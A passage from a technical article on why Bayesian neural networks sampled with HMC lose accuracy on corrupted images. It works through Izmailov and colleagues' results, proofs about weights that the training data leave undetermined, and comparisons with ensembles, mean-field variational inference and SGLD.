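People also hoped that Bayesian averaging would lower confidence on strange images, and a method can do that well while making more mistakes.

Suppose a single network labels 60% of some badly corrupted images correctly, always with confidence 0.95. A BMA labels only 50% correctly, always with confidence 0.5. If both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, the average log-likelihood is −2.11 for the single network and −1.79 for the BMA. The calibration error is 0.35 for the single network and zero for the BMA. The BMA is therefore better on both measures, even though it is less accurate.

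In the follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, the small CIFAR-10 network's Bayesian model average (BMA) had better log-likelihood and expected calibration error across the corruptions, on average, than the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The BMA therefore provided some of the intended caution. But when the corruption was strong, the ensemble did much better than the BMA on both measures. It was also more accurate and took far less computation.

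On some corruptions, the BMA lost even its advantage over MAP. At intensity 5, it had worse log-likelihood and ECE than MAP on pixelation and on impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. In the 20-layer network, its average log-likelihood across all corruptions at intensity 5 was slightly worse than MAP's, and the ECE results varied by corruption.

In these cases, the BMA fails by its own standard. If it had misclassified pixelated images with suitably low confidence, the user could have set them aside. The scores don't show whether its confidence was too high or too low. On clean CIFAR-10 images, HMC was somewhat underconfident, as was every other method except the single network, which was very overconfident.

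Individual HMC samples behave quite differently from their average. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the probability that successive samples gave to the correct label for some clean test images, and it swung between nearly one and nearly zero. Many samples were confidently wrong, and the average was well calibrated only because others were confidently right. Averaging works this way when right and wrong samples occur in the proportions that the evidence warrants, but nothing in the training data ensures those proportions on a corrupted image.

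### Detecting images that belong to no known class

HMC did best at detecting unfamiliar images. In these tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and images from elsewhere, and the experimenters check whether it is less confident about the outside images. The outside images have no correct label among the ten classes, so the tests don't measure accuracy. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen outside image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

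Izmailov and colleagues took unfamiliar images from two datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The CIFAR-100 photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of object, while SVHN contains images of house numbers. They compared HMC with the deep ensemble and with two methods designed to detect such images, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector.

| Method | AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
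| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly ahead of the ensemble on both CIFAR-100 and the house numbers. It also equalled ODIN on CIFAR-100, but both specialised methods were far better on the house numbers, which ought to be the easier case.

Wang and Aitchison repeated the comparison with the same HMC samples and with ensembles that they trained themselves. Their scores for HMC were similar, at 0.851 on CIFAR-100 and 0.874 on house numbers, but their ensemble scored lower, at 0.830 and 0.788. HMC's lead on house numbers was therefore about 0.09, compared with about 0.03 in the earlier paper, which is a reason not to rely on its exact size. They also report a more practical measure, the share of unfamiliar images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Under HMC, 46% of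 the CIFAR-100 images and 30% of the house numbers pass, compared with 49% and 45% for the ensemble and 58% and 63% for a single network.

Near-exact averaging lowered confidence on images from unknown classes at least as well as an ensemble did, but it was clearly less accurate on corrupted images of known classes. These results are compatible because a method that improves detection can make classification worse. However, good detection doesn't require losing this much accuracy, since the ensemble came close to HMC at detecting CIFAR-100 images and was six points more accurate on corrupted images.

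Anyone who judges a Bayesian network only by its detection scores would miss the failure. But a reader who saw only the pixelation result might wrongly conclude that the HMC samples contain no useful information about uncertainty.

### Have other groups found the same?

There are few independent replications. The main results come from two teams that both included Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson. Wang and Aitchison, and Sharma and colleagues, retested the released samples and confirmed that they do poorly on corrupted images, which rules out a simple mistake in the original evaluation. Wang and Aitchison also retested the small convolutional network's samples on MNIST-C. But all these retests used the original samples, so any flaw in the sampling would carry over.

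In a separate HMC study from astronomy, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, Mohan and Scaife (2024) trained a convolutional network with about 232,000 weights on only 584 radio images of galaxies. The network sorted galaxies into two types, according to whether they are brighter near the centre or near the edges. Mohan and Scaife ran two chains and kept 200 samples. Their trajectories were about one thirtieth as long as the 2021 rule would give for their prior. Shorter trajectories make each step of the chain less effective, so they kept only every thousandth sample to compensate.

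On familiar galaxies, HMC got 6.2% of the test images wrong without data augmentation and 4.2% with it. The MAP solution got 5.8% wrong and the ensemble 7.7%. The test set contained only 104 images, so each accounts for about one percentage point, and most of these differences amount to one or two galaxies. Still, HMC showed no sign of the large penalty seen with 50 or 100 MNIST digits, even though 584 images is very few for pictures of 150 by 150 pixels. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the galaxy task has two classes instead of ten and uses a convolutional network, but they suggest that the small-data penalty depends on more than the number of images.

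HMC was also much better calibrated than the ensemble on these familiar galaxies. The team's entropy-based calibration error was 12.7 for HMC without augmentation and 24.4 for the ensemble. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, the two had been about equally well calibrated on clean images.

Mohan and Scaife then tested two kinds of shift. One set contained 117 galaxies of the same two types, observed with a newer telescope, MeerKAT. The other contained galaxies photographed in visible light, which look quite different and have other class labels. For each image they computed an "energy" from the network's outputs before the softmax, $-\log \sum_i e^{f_i}$, and averaged it over the samples. Unfamiliar images should have higher energy. They compared histograms of these values by eye, and only HMC clearly separated all three sets.

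This agrees with the good detection scores on CIFAR-10 but does not address the accuracy problem. The MeerKAT galaxies have expert labels, so the team could have measured how many HMC classifies correctly, but they used the galaxies only to test detection. A network that detects a change of telescope is useful to a survey astronomer if someone can inspect the flagged galaxies, but much less useful if a new survey produces millions of galaxies and all of them look unfamiliar.

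There is even less evidence outside images. Izmailov and his colleagues ran HMC on film reviews and numerical data, but they reported results under shift only for images. The closest test, by Sharma and colleagues, used three numerical datasets but mostly did not use the standard posterior. No independent group appears to have published a new HMC run that measures accuracy on corrupted inputs of any kind. Estimates of the lost accuracy therefore come from a handful of networks trained on two small image datasets.

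## Why does the posterior keep random weights on inputs that never varied?

Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in all 60,000 training images. The first-layer weights attached to those pixels have no effect on the training predictions, so the training data contain no information about them. Ordinary training shrinks such weights to zero, but a sample from the posterior has random values there. These values do no harm while the edge stays black, but when a corrupted test image has brighter pixels there, the network multiplies them by the random weights and passes the result to later layers. Izmailov and colleagues prove a general version of this argument and offer it as the explanation for the failure under shift.

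### Pixels that are always black

Suppose that pixel $i$ is zero in every training image, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the first layer. The pixel contributes $x^i w_{ij}$ to the unit's input, which is zero on every training image whatever the value of $w_{ij}$. The likelihood therefore depends only on the other weights, $w_{\text{rest}}$. If the prior also treats $w_{ij}$ as independent of the others, as the usual Gaussian prior does, Bayes' rule gives

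$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}{Z}\; p(w_{ij}) = p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(w_{ij})$$

where $Z$ is a constant. This is Lemma 1 in the follow-up paper by Izmailov and colleagues. The posterior of $w_{ij}$ is exactly its prior, however many images the training set contains.

The MAP solution maximises this product by maximising each factor separately. For a Gaussian prior, $p(w_{ij})$ is highest at zero, so the MAP weight is zero.

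MAP and the full posterior therefore both rely only on the prior for this weight. MAP takes the prior's peak, while sampling reproduces its spread. With many such weights, the peak is very unlike a typical draw. If 100 weights each have a prior variance of 1/100, the value used in the MNIST experiments, a typical draw is a vector of length about 1, and a draw close to the zero vector practically never occurs. In a 28 by 28 picture of a unit's weights, the MAP weights form a structured pattern that fades to zero at the edges, while the HMC weights look like noise all over.

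Training brings these weights to zero only through weight decay. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, describe a "frozen subspace" of weights in which gradient descent learns nothing, and conclude that large networks need small initial weights to generalise well. Without weight decay, a weight on a black pixel stays at its starting value. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by switching weight decay off. Their networks stayed about as robust as before, because the standard starting values are already small. When they progressively widened the range of starting weights from ±0.001 to ±1, accuracy fell on most corruptions. An ordinary network therefore needs either weight decay or small starting weights for this protection.

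### What a random weight does to a prediction

A network with two inputs and one unit is enough to show the effect:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), \qquad \text{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$$

Suppose that $x_2 = 0$ in all the training data, and that the data fix $w_1$ at 1. By Lemma 1, $w_2$ keeps its prior, which we take to be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A test input now arrives with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = c$. MAP has $w_2 = 0$ and predicts 1 for every $c$. The BMA predicts the average of $\max(0, 1 + c\,w_2)$ over the random $w_2$, which is

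$$\Phi(1/c) + c\,\varphi(1/c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and $\varphi$ is its density.

| $c$ | MAP prediction | BMA prediction | Share of samples that output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.76 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 4.51 | 46% |

The random weights don't cancel in the average, even though positive and negative values are equally likely, because the ReLU replaces negative sums with 0. At $c = 3$, a weight of $+1$ gives $1 + 3 = 4$ and a weight of $-1$ gives $1 - 3 = -2$. The mean of these is 1, the right answer, but the ReLU turns the $-2$ into 0, which raises the mean to 2.

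Without the ReLU, the errors cancel. The prediction $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ has mean 1 for every $c$ and standard deviation $c$. Izmailov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. The posterior is then Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and MAP and the BMA make the same prediction on every input, shifted or not. The BMA's error bars widen away from the training data, as intended.

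A linear classifier is nearly as safe. Suppose it turns the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation for the average probability when the score is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $r^2$:

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi r^2/8}}\right)$$

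Here $m = 1$ and $r = c$. MAP gives probability 0.73 for every $c$, while the BMA gives about 0.62 at $c = 3$ and 0.54 at $c = 10$. The variance appears only in the denominator, so it moves the probability towards one half but never across it. The predicted class and the accuracy therefore stay the same.

A ReLU removes this guarantee. Let the probability of class A be $\sigma(f - 1.5)$, where $f$ is the ReLU unit from before. MAP gives A a probability of 0.38 for every $c$, so it always chooses class B. The BMA's probability for A, computed by numerical integration, is 0.49 at $c = 3$ and 0.56 at $c = 10$, so at $c = 10$ it chooses A. Without the ReLU, and with everything else unchanged, the BMA's probability for A at $c = 10$ is 0.48, so it still chooses B. Random weights on a new input can always lower confidence, but in these examples they change the predicted class only when the model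 is non-linear in its weights.

Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that their averaged prediction has the same decision boundary as the trained network, even for a deep ReLU network. This doesn't contradict the example, because their proof replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, which removes the non-linearity that causes the switch. HMC keeps that non-linearity because it runs every sampled network without the approximation.

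Proposition 1 extends the example to networks of any depth. A ReLU has the property that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the formerly black pixel has a very large value $c$, one can therefore pull $c$ out through all the layers, and the outputs before the softmax take the form

$$c \cdot A(w) + \Delta$$

$A(w)$ depends only on the weights, including the random ones on the black pixel. $\Delta$ contains everything the rest of the image contributes, and it stays bounded as $c$ grows. In the two-input example, $A(w)$ is $\text{ReLU}(w_2)$, whose mean is about 0.4, and the BMA's prediction grows by about 0.4 for each unit of $c$.

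Multiplying all ten of a classifier's outputs by $c$ doesn't change which is largest. Once $c$ is large enough, a sampled network therefore predicts the class with the largest entry in $A(w)$, provided one entry is clearly larger than the rest. It then gives every image the same label, and averaging over such networks can't recover the digit. The MAP prediction doesn't depend on $c$.

### From single pixels to any constant direction

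Pixels that are exactly zero are a special case, and one could delete them. Researchers usually shift and rescale images before training, however, so a black pixel may reach the network as a fixed negative number. The weight on such a pixel then affects the training predictions, but only by adding a constant to the unit's input, as the bias $b_j$ also does. The data can determine the sum of these two constants but not how much each contributes.

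Proposition 2 covers this case and every other linear relation among the inputs. Suppose that all training images satisfy

$$\sum_{i} a_i x^i = a_0$$

for some fixed numbers $a_i$, scaled so that their squares, including that of $a_0$, sum to one. Suppose also that the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance $\alpha^2$. Then for every unit $j$, the combination

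$$w_j^{a} = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} - a_0 b_j$$

has the posterior $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$, which is its prior. MAP sets it to zero. When a test image breaks the relation, the BMA's prediction depends on the size of the break and the MAP prediction does not.

The proof reduces this to the case of the black pixel. It first treats the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals one, so the relation becomes a combination of inputs that is always zero. It then rotates the coordinates so that this combination becomes an input of its own. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged, because the two rotations cancel in the weighted sum. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is also unchanged by any rotation. In the new coordinates, one input is zero throughout training and its weight has an independent Gaussian prior, so Lemma 1 applies.

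If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in the training images, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. When the sum must be 1, the MAP weights are 0.5 and 0.5, while posterior samples might contain 0.7 and 0.3, or −0.2 and 1.2. All of these pairs give the same output until a test image has different values at the two pixels. Rotating the coordinates so that the inputs are $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the two-input network from before.

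The exact result needs the Gaussian prior, since a Laplace prior changes shape when rotated. A similar result holds for any prior. Moving the weights along the constant direction never changes the likelihood, so once the other combinations of weights are fixed, the posterior along that direction matches the prior conditioned on those combinations. This makes the Laplace prior's failure in the experiments unsurprising.

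The proposition also explains the poor results with 50 training digits. Fifty points span at most 49 dimensions around their mean, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at least 735 independent directions are exactly constant in such a training set. Ordinary test digits vary along many of them. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the BMA caught up with MAP at 1,000 images because other digits also hardly vary in most of the directions in which those 1,000 hardly vary.

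### Image patches

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, 5 by 5 pixels in these experiments, and applies the same 25 weights at every position. A weight that multiplies a black border pixel at one position multiplies a pixel in the middle of a digit at another, so black borders alone don't leave any of these weights undetermined.

However, we can treat the convolutional layer as a fully connected layer that takes patches as its inputs, one at a time. Proposition 3 applies the earlier argument to the set of all patches from all training images. If every patch satisfies the same linear relation, the posterior for the matching combination of filter weights is the same as its prior, and MAP sets that combination to zero. A test image whose patches break the relation then disturbs the BMA's predictions.

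Exact relations are rarer among patches than among whole images, because one image contains hundreds of patches and each patch has few dimensions. Approximate relations are common, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. For example, a fine chequerboard pattern makes up very little of an ordinary photograph. How widely the argument applies in practice therefore depends on directions that vary slightly rather than not at all.

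### Directions that vary a little

The propositions say nothing about nearly constant directions, but a linear model with Gaussian noise gives a good idea of what to expect. Let $u$ be the input along one direction, with mean zero and variance $s$ over $n$ training examples, and suppose that the target is $y = w u$ plus noise of variance $v$. Before the data arrive, $w$ has variance $\alpha^2$. In Gaussian models, precisions (the inverses of variances) add up. The prior contributes $1/\alpha^2$ and the data contribute $ns/v$, so

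$$\text{posterior variance} = \frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + ns/v}$$

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the matrix version, which covers many weights at once. Its example fits the slope and intercept of a straight line to a single data point. Infinitely many lines pass through the point, and their slopes and intercepts form a second line in the space of the two parameters. The posterior's width depends only on the prior along this second line, and mainly on the noise across it.

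The table shows how much of the prior variance survives when $\alpha^2 = 0.01$ and $v = 1$.

| Input variance $s$ | 60,000 examples | 1,000 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9% | 67% |

The changeover happens at $s = v/(n\alpha^2)$, where the data and the prior contribute equally. For 60,000 examples, this is about 0.0017. The posterior can stay wide along a direction that varies slightly, but with plenty of data the direction has to be nearly constant.

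The MAP weight along such a direction stays close to zero. In the same model, MAP multiplies the weight that would best fit the data by the share of prior variance that the data have removed. With 60,000 examples and $s = 0.000001$, that share is 0.0006. If the true weight is zero, noise in the targets moves the MAP weight by only about 0.002, whereas posterior samples have a standard deviation of 0.1.

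For classifiers, the formula is only a rough guide, and it probably overstates how much the data determine the weights. In a logistic model, each example contributes $p(1-p)$ instead of $1/v$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. An example classified with 99% confidence contributes about 0.01, a hundredth of its contribution in the table. If a network fits its training images confidently, the data may therefore leave many more directions undetermined than the column for 60,000 examples suggests.

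Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, had already studied posterior contraction, which they define as the total prior variance of the weights minus the total posterior variance. They proved that a linear model with $k$ weights and $n < k$ examples has $k - n$ directions in which the posterior variance equals the prior variance. But they concluded that the undetermined directions contain no additional information about the function and could be left out to save computation. In one experiment, they trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points in the plane, then moved its weights by about half their total length within the 500 least determined directions. Every point kept the same label. A move about a hundred times smaller along the three best-determined directions clearly shifted the boundary between the classes.

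Their experiment is compatible with the failure under shift, because weights can be undetermined for two reasons. Some changes to the weights hardly alter the function anywhere, since the network can compute the same function in many ways. Other changes alter the function only on inputs unlike the training data. The points in the plane had two coordinates, and both varied in training, so no input direction was constant. MNIST has many constant directions, and random weights along them make no difference until the inputs change in those directions.

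### Checks on the trained networks

Izmailov and colleagues tested the propositions on real posterior samples. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by variance, so training images hardly differ along the last components. They then projected the first-layer weights of HMC samples and MAP solutions onto each component, with several prior scales. Along the low-variance components, the spread of the HMC weights almost exactly matched the prior, and the MAP weights were close to zero. The convolutional network showed the same pattern when they used the components of 5 by 5 patches.

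This confirms the claim about weights but doesn't show that the random weights cause the mistakes. To test whether they do, the team added Gaussian noise to MNIST test images along chosen components only. When the noise lay along the 50 highest-variance components, the BMA and MAP were similarly robust. When it lay along the 50 lowest-variance components, only MAP remained very accurate.

This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the networks, the digits and the kind of noise were the same in both conditions and only the direction of the noise changed. If the BMA were generally worse at handling noisy images, it should have fallen behind MAP in both. But the experiment covers only one dataset, and the team ran neither check on the 20-layer network. They expect their analysis to apply to deeper networks because the large and small networks were vulnerable to similar corruptions.

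### Why noise does more harm than moving the digit

A corruption disturbs a sampled network more when it moves the image further along directions where the weights are more random. Gaussian noise moves the image equally far, on average, in every direction. Along a direction that never varied in training, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, so moving the image a distance of 3 changes a first-layer unit's input by about 0.3. In the linear model with 60,000 examples, the weight along a direction with input variance 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.004, so the same move produces a random change of about 0.01. If noise moves the image this far along each of 100 constant directions, the total change in each first-layer unit's input has a standard deviation of about 3. A MAP solution has zero weights along these directions, so noise along them does not affect it.

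Translating a digit a few pixels to the left gives a convolutional network almost the same patches in different places. Izmailov and colleagues compared patches from original and corrupted digits along the principal components, and found that translation left the distribution unchanged while Gaussian noise added variance along every component. This explains why shifting or rotating a digit did the BMA much less relative harm than noise did. A fully connected network has less protection against translation, because a digit that moves far enough lands on border pixels that were always black in the training images.

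Brightness and fog also harmed the BMA badly. One cause in the fully connected network is that brightening the whole image raises all the border pixels above black, and the network then multiplies each of them by a random weight.

The convolutional network has no border weights, and there the damage comes through the sum of a filter's weights. If a corruption adds the same amount $c$ to every pixel, then, apart from the edges of the image, the filter's output changes by

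$$c \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}$$

at every position, where $w_{kl}$ are the weights in the filter. On MNIST, the brightness corruption raises the average pixel by 1.44 standard deviations and fog by 0.89. If 25 weights each have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5, so brightness would typically move the output of a filter drawn from the prior by about 0.7. When the sum is sufficiently negative, the filter's output falls below zero everywhere. The ReLU then returns zero at every position, and whatever the filter had detected is lost to the later layers.

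This effect is related to the one in the propositions but differs from it. The average brightness of a patch varies in MNIST, from empty background to the middle of a thick stroke, so the training data partly constrain the network's response to it. A uniform shift is harmful because it moves all patches the same way, including the background, which was always black in training. Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed separate priors for the two problems, and the one aimed at low-variance directions hardly helped with brightness and fog.

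### How much the argument proves

Lemma 1 and the other propositions' claims about the posterior are simple and hard to dispute, but the claims about predictions need more care. The formal proof of Proposition 1 assumes that all weights other than those on the constant input have some fixed maximum size. A Gaussian prior sets no maximum, so the proof as written doesn't cover the networks in the experiments.

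The gap looks repairable. The bound is there to keep $\Delta$, the contribution of the rest of the image, small compared with $c \cdot A(w)$. Any single network has finite weights, so its $\Delta$ stays bounded as $c$ grows, though no single bound covers all networks. The average of $\Delta$ is also finite, because a Gaussian prior makes very large weights extremely rare and a classifier's likelihood can't exceed one. Without the assumption, the result should still hold for each sampled network once $c$ is large enough, but no single value of $c$ is large enough for all of them.

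A more important limit is that the proposition concerns very large $c$, while a real pixel has a maximum brightness. Within the normal range, the theory establishes that the BMA's prediction depends on a direction that the MAP prediction ignores, but not that the BMA must be less accurate. The prediction might change without changing the most probable label, as in the linear classifier. The new direction might also contain useful information, which the MAP prediction would miss and the BMA's random weights would use poorly. How much accuracy the BMA loses depends on how many directions a corruption disturbs, how strongly it disturbs them, and how much of the disturbance survives the later layers.

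Later layers can also have weights that the training data don't determine. A "dead neuron" is a hidden unit that outputs zero on every training image. It affects the next layer like a black pixel, so its outgoing weights keep their prior. A corrupted image may activate the unit and send random signals to the next layer. This result is conditional on the weights of the earlier layers, which determine which units are dead, so the dead units can differ between posterior samples. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that dead units might be common in very deep networks with many surplus weights, but they did not count them.

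Which relations among the inputs leave weights undetermined depends on what the network computes. Ordinary layers take weighted sums, so linear relations have this effect. Izmailov and colleagues also analyse a network that multiplies powers of its inputs, with the weights as exponents. In that network, a product of powers that is always 1 in training leaves an exponent undetermined. If that exponent has a standard Gaussian prior and the product rises to 3 at test time, averaging over the exponent multiplies the BMA prediction by 1.8, while the MAP prediction stays the same.

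Beyond the first layer, undetermined changes to the weights need not follow straight lines. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) describes continuous curves through weight space along which a non-linear network's function stays the same. The directions in Proposition 2 are straight because the first layer takes weighted sums of the raw inputs before any non-linearity acts. The variance formula is therefore much more trustworthy for the first layer than for the network as a whole.

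The explanation fits noise better than blur. Blurring removes fine detail, which is where patches of ordinary photographs vary least. A blurred photograph should therefore move less along the low-variance directions of the first layer. Yet both CIFAR-10 networks were among the most vulnerable to blur. The trouble may arise in later layers, where a blurred image can produce combinations of features that never occurred in training, but the published checks cover only first-layer weights. Izmailov and colleagues also did not measure how much of the 25-point deficit on pixelated images comes from undetermined weights.

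## Why do cheaper approximations often hold up better?

Under HMC, a weight that the training data don't determine keeps the full spread of its prior, and a corrupted image can turn that spread into random signals. Most cheaper methods give such a weight a value near zero or a much narrower spread, so the same image disturbs their predictions less. In their follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues offer this explanation for deep ensembles, dropout, variational inference and SWAG. The explanation works well for noise but less well for other corruptions. It also doesn't seem to explain SGLD, the small-batch sampler that did best on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

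### Methods built on ordinary training

Each member of a deep ensemble is roughly a MAP solution. If two neighbouring pixels always had equal values in training, every member gives them nearly equal weights. The members differ in many other ways, but a difference between these two pixels in a test image has little effect on any member's predictions.

This alone would make an ensemble only as robust as a single network, but the ensemble of 50 was six percentage points more accurate than a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The extra accuracy presumably comes from averaging networks that make different mistakes about features that did vary in training. An ensemble therefore gets much of the benefit of averaging without the random weights, but it gives no warning when an input changes in a direction that all its members ignore.

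SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in ordinary training. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov tested, does this for several networks. Weight decay is the only thing that changes a weight along a constant direction, whichever images are in the batch, so the weight is close to zero and hardly changing by the time SWAG starts recording. The fitted Gaussian is therefore very narrow in that direction.

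Dropout, which randomly switches off units, also leaves the trained weights close to a MAP solution, in which the weights along the constant input directions are zero. A zero weight contributes nothing whether its unit is on or off, so those directions don't affect the output of any random pass.

All three methods depend on the optimiser leaving these weights small. Small starting values are usually enough for this, even without weight decay, but not every point estimate is robust. Izmailov and colleagues also trained their MNIST networks with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature to choose its steps, and these networks did comparatively poorly on corrupted digits. They suspected that the lack of weight decay was the cause, but adding a simple penalty on large weights didn't help. Two common alternatives to plain gradient descent, Adam and Adadelta, did about as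 well as plain gradient descent on the convolutional network and somewhat worse on the fully connected one.

### Why variational inference depends on the shape of the approximation

Variational inference chooses a simple distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The left-hand term is larger when weights drawn from $q$ fit the training data. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from the prior. An undetermined combination of weights has no effect on the fit, so it affects only the KL term, which is smallest when $q$ matches the prior.

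A Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix can match the prior along any direction. Izmailov and colleagues show that the best such Gaussian gives combinations of weights that the training data don't determine their full prior spread, just as the true posterior does. A variational method this flexible would therefore have the same fault as HMC, but it is hardly practical even for the small MNIST network, where the covariance matrix would have about 36 billion separate entries.

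The usual choice is mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. This distribution can't represent that one weight must be low when another is high. In the two-pixel example, it can keep the sum of the weights accurate only by making both Gaussians narrow, which also narrows the distribution of the weights' difference.

A linear model shows how large the effect is. Let the two pixels share a value $u$ with variance $s$, let the target be $(w_1 + w_2)u$ plus noise of variance $v$, and let each weight have prior variance $\alpha^2$. If $q$ gives each weight variance $\sigma^2$, the parts of the objective that depend on $\sigma^2$ are

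$$-\frac{ns}{v}\,\sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

and the maximum is at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + ns/v}$$

With 60,000 examples, $\alpha^2 = 0.01$ and $s = v = 1$, the standard deviations are as follows.

| Distribution | $w_1 + w_2$ | $w_1 - w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| True posterior | 0.004 | 0.141 |
| Best unrestricted Gaussian | 0.004 | 0.141 |
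| Best mean-field Gaussian | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| MAP | 0 | 0 |

If a corrupted image has the values 1 and −1 at the two pixels, the model's output is $w_1 - w_2$. The random error in this output is about 24 times smaller under the mean-field approximation than under the true posterior. The approximation is more robust to this corruption because it greatly underestimates the posterior variance of $w_1 - w_2$.

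The protection disappears when the constant direction involves only one input. If a pixel is zero in every training image, its weight doesn't have to compensate for any other weight, so the mean-field Gaussian can match the prior on that weight. Izmailov and colleagues point out this exception. MNIST has many such pixels, so one would expect mean-field inference to have trouble with noisy digits too.

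They tested it on the small fully connected MNIST network. (Their table labels the column for clean images CIFAR-10, but the text describes MNIST.)

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
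| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Under Gaussian noise, the mean-field network recovers most of the accuracy that HMC loses. The expected harm from black pixels depends on how the images are rescaled. If black pixels have the value −0.4 instead of zero, a change in either the weight on a black pixel or the bias has to be offset by a change in the other. In the linear model with 60,000 examples, the mean-field standard deviation for that weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.01. This rescaling would help explain why the mean-field network did so much better than HMC.

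The brightness and stripe results need another explanation. MAP already has weights near zero on the constant directions, so a method can't beat it by 18 points on brightness just by shrinking those weights. Variational training adds random variation to the weights at every step, which may lead it to solutions that are less sensitive to disturbances in general, but the experiment didn't test this.

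Narrow distributions can also do harm, because a method that understates its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs will sometimes be confidently wrong on them. Seligmann and colleagues tested mean-field inference on a small dataset about the energy needs of buildings. On ordinary test splits, its average log-likelihood was −1.0, better than the −1.7 of a single network. On splits that held out a middle range of one input for testing, it fell to −64.3, compared with −7.7 for the single network. The mean squared errors were much closer, at 44 for mean-field inference and 34 for the single network, so most of the difference in log-likelihood comes from overconfidence. The 95% interval around −64.3 extends 79 in each direction, which suggests that a few splits account for most of the loss.

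### SGLD does not fit the explanation

In the 2021 runs, Izmailov and colleagues measured how accurate several approximations were on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and how closely their predictions matched HMC's. Agreement is the share of images on which a method chooses the same label as HMC. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's ten class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions. The approximations included plain SGLD and three variants: one with momentum, one that also raises and lowers the step size in cycles, and one that does both and rescales the step for each weight.

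| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 78.80% | 77.99% | 0.214 |
| SGLD with momentum | 78.20% | 78.98% | 0.203 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 76.99% | 79.29% | 0.220 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 76.43% | 80.93% | 0.194 |
| Mean-field | 75.40% | 75.47% | 0.245 |
| Cyclical SGLD, rescaled | 73.42% | 79.65% | 0.205 |
| Single network | 71.04% | 72.01% | 0.334 |
| HMC | 70.91% | 86.00% | 0.133 |

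The last row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

SGLD was the most accurate, almost eight points ahead of HMC. Yet it is a sampler, and in theory it should give undetermined weights their full prior spread. The training data produce no gradient for such a weight, so batch noise does not affect it, and at a small step size its variance settles almost exactly at the prior's. The runs were also long enough for this to happen. They used a step size of $10^{-6}$, a prior variance of 1/5 and 512 batches per epoch, and the first 1,000 epochs were discarded. By then, a weight that started at zero would have reached about 92% of its prior variance.

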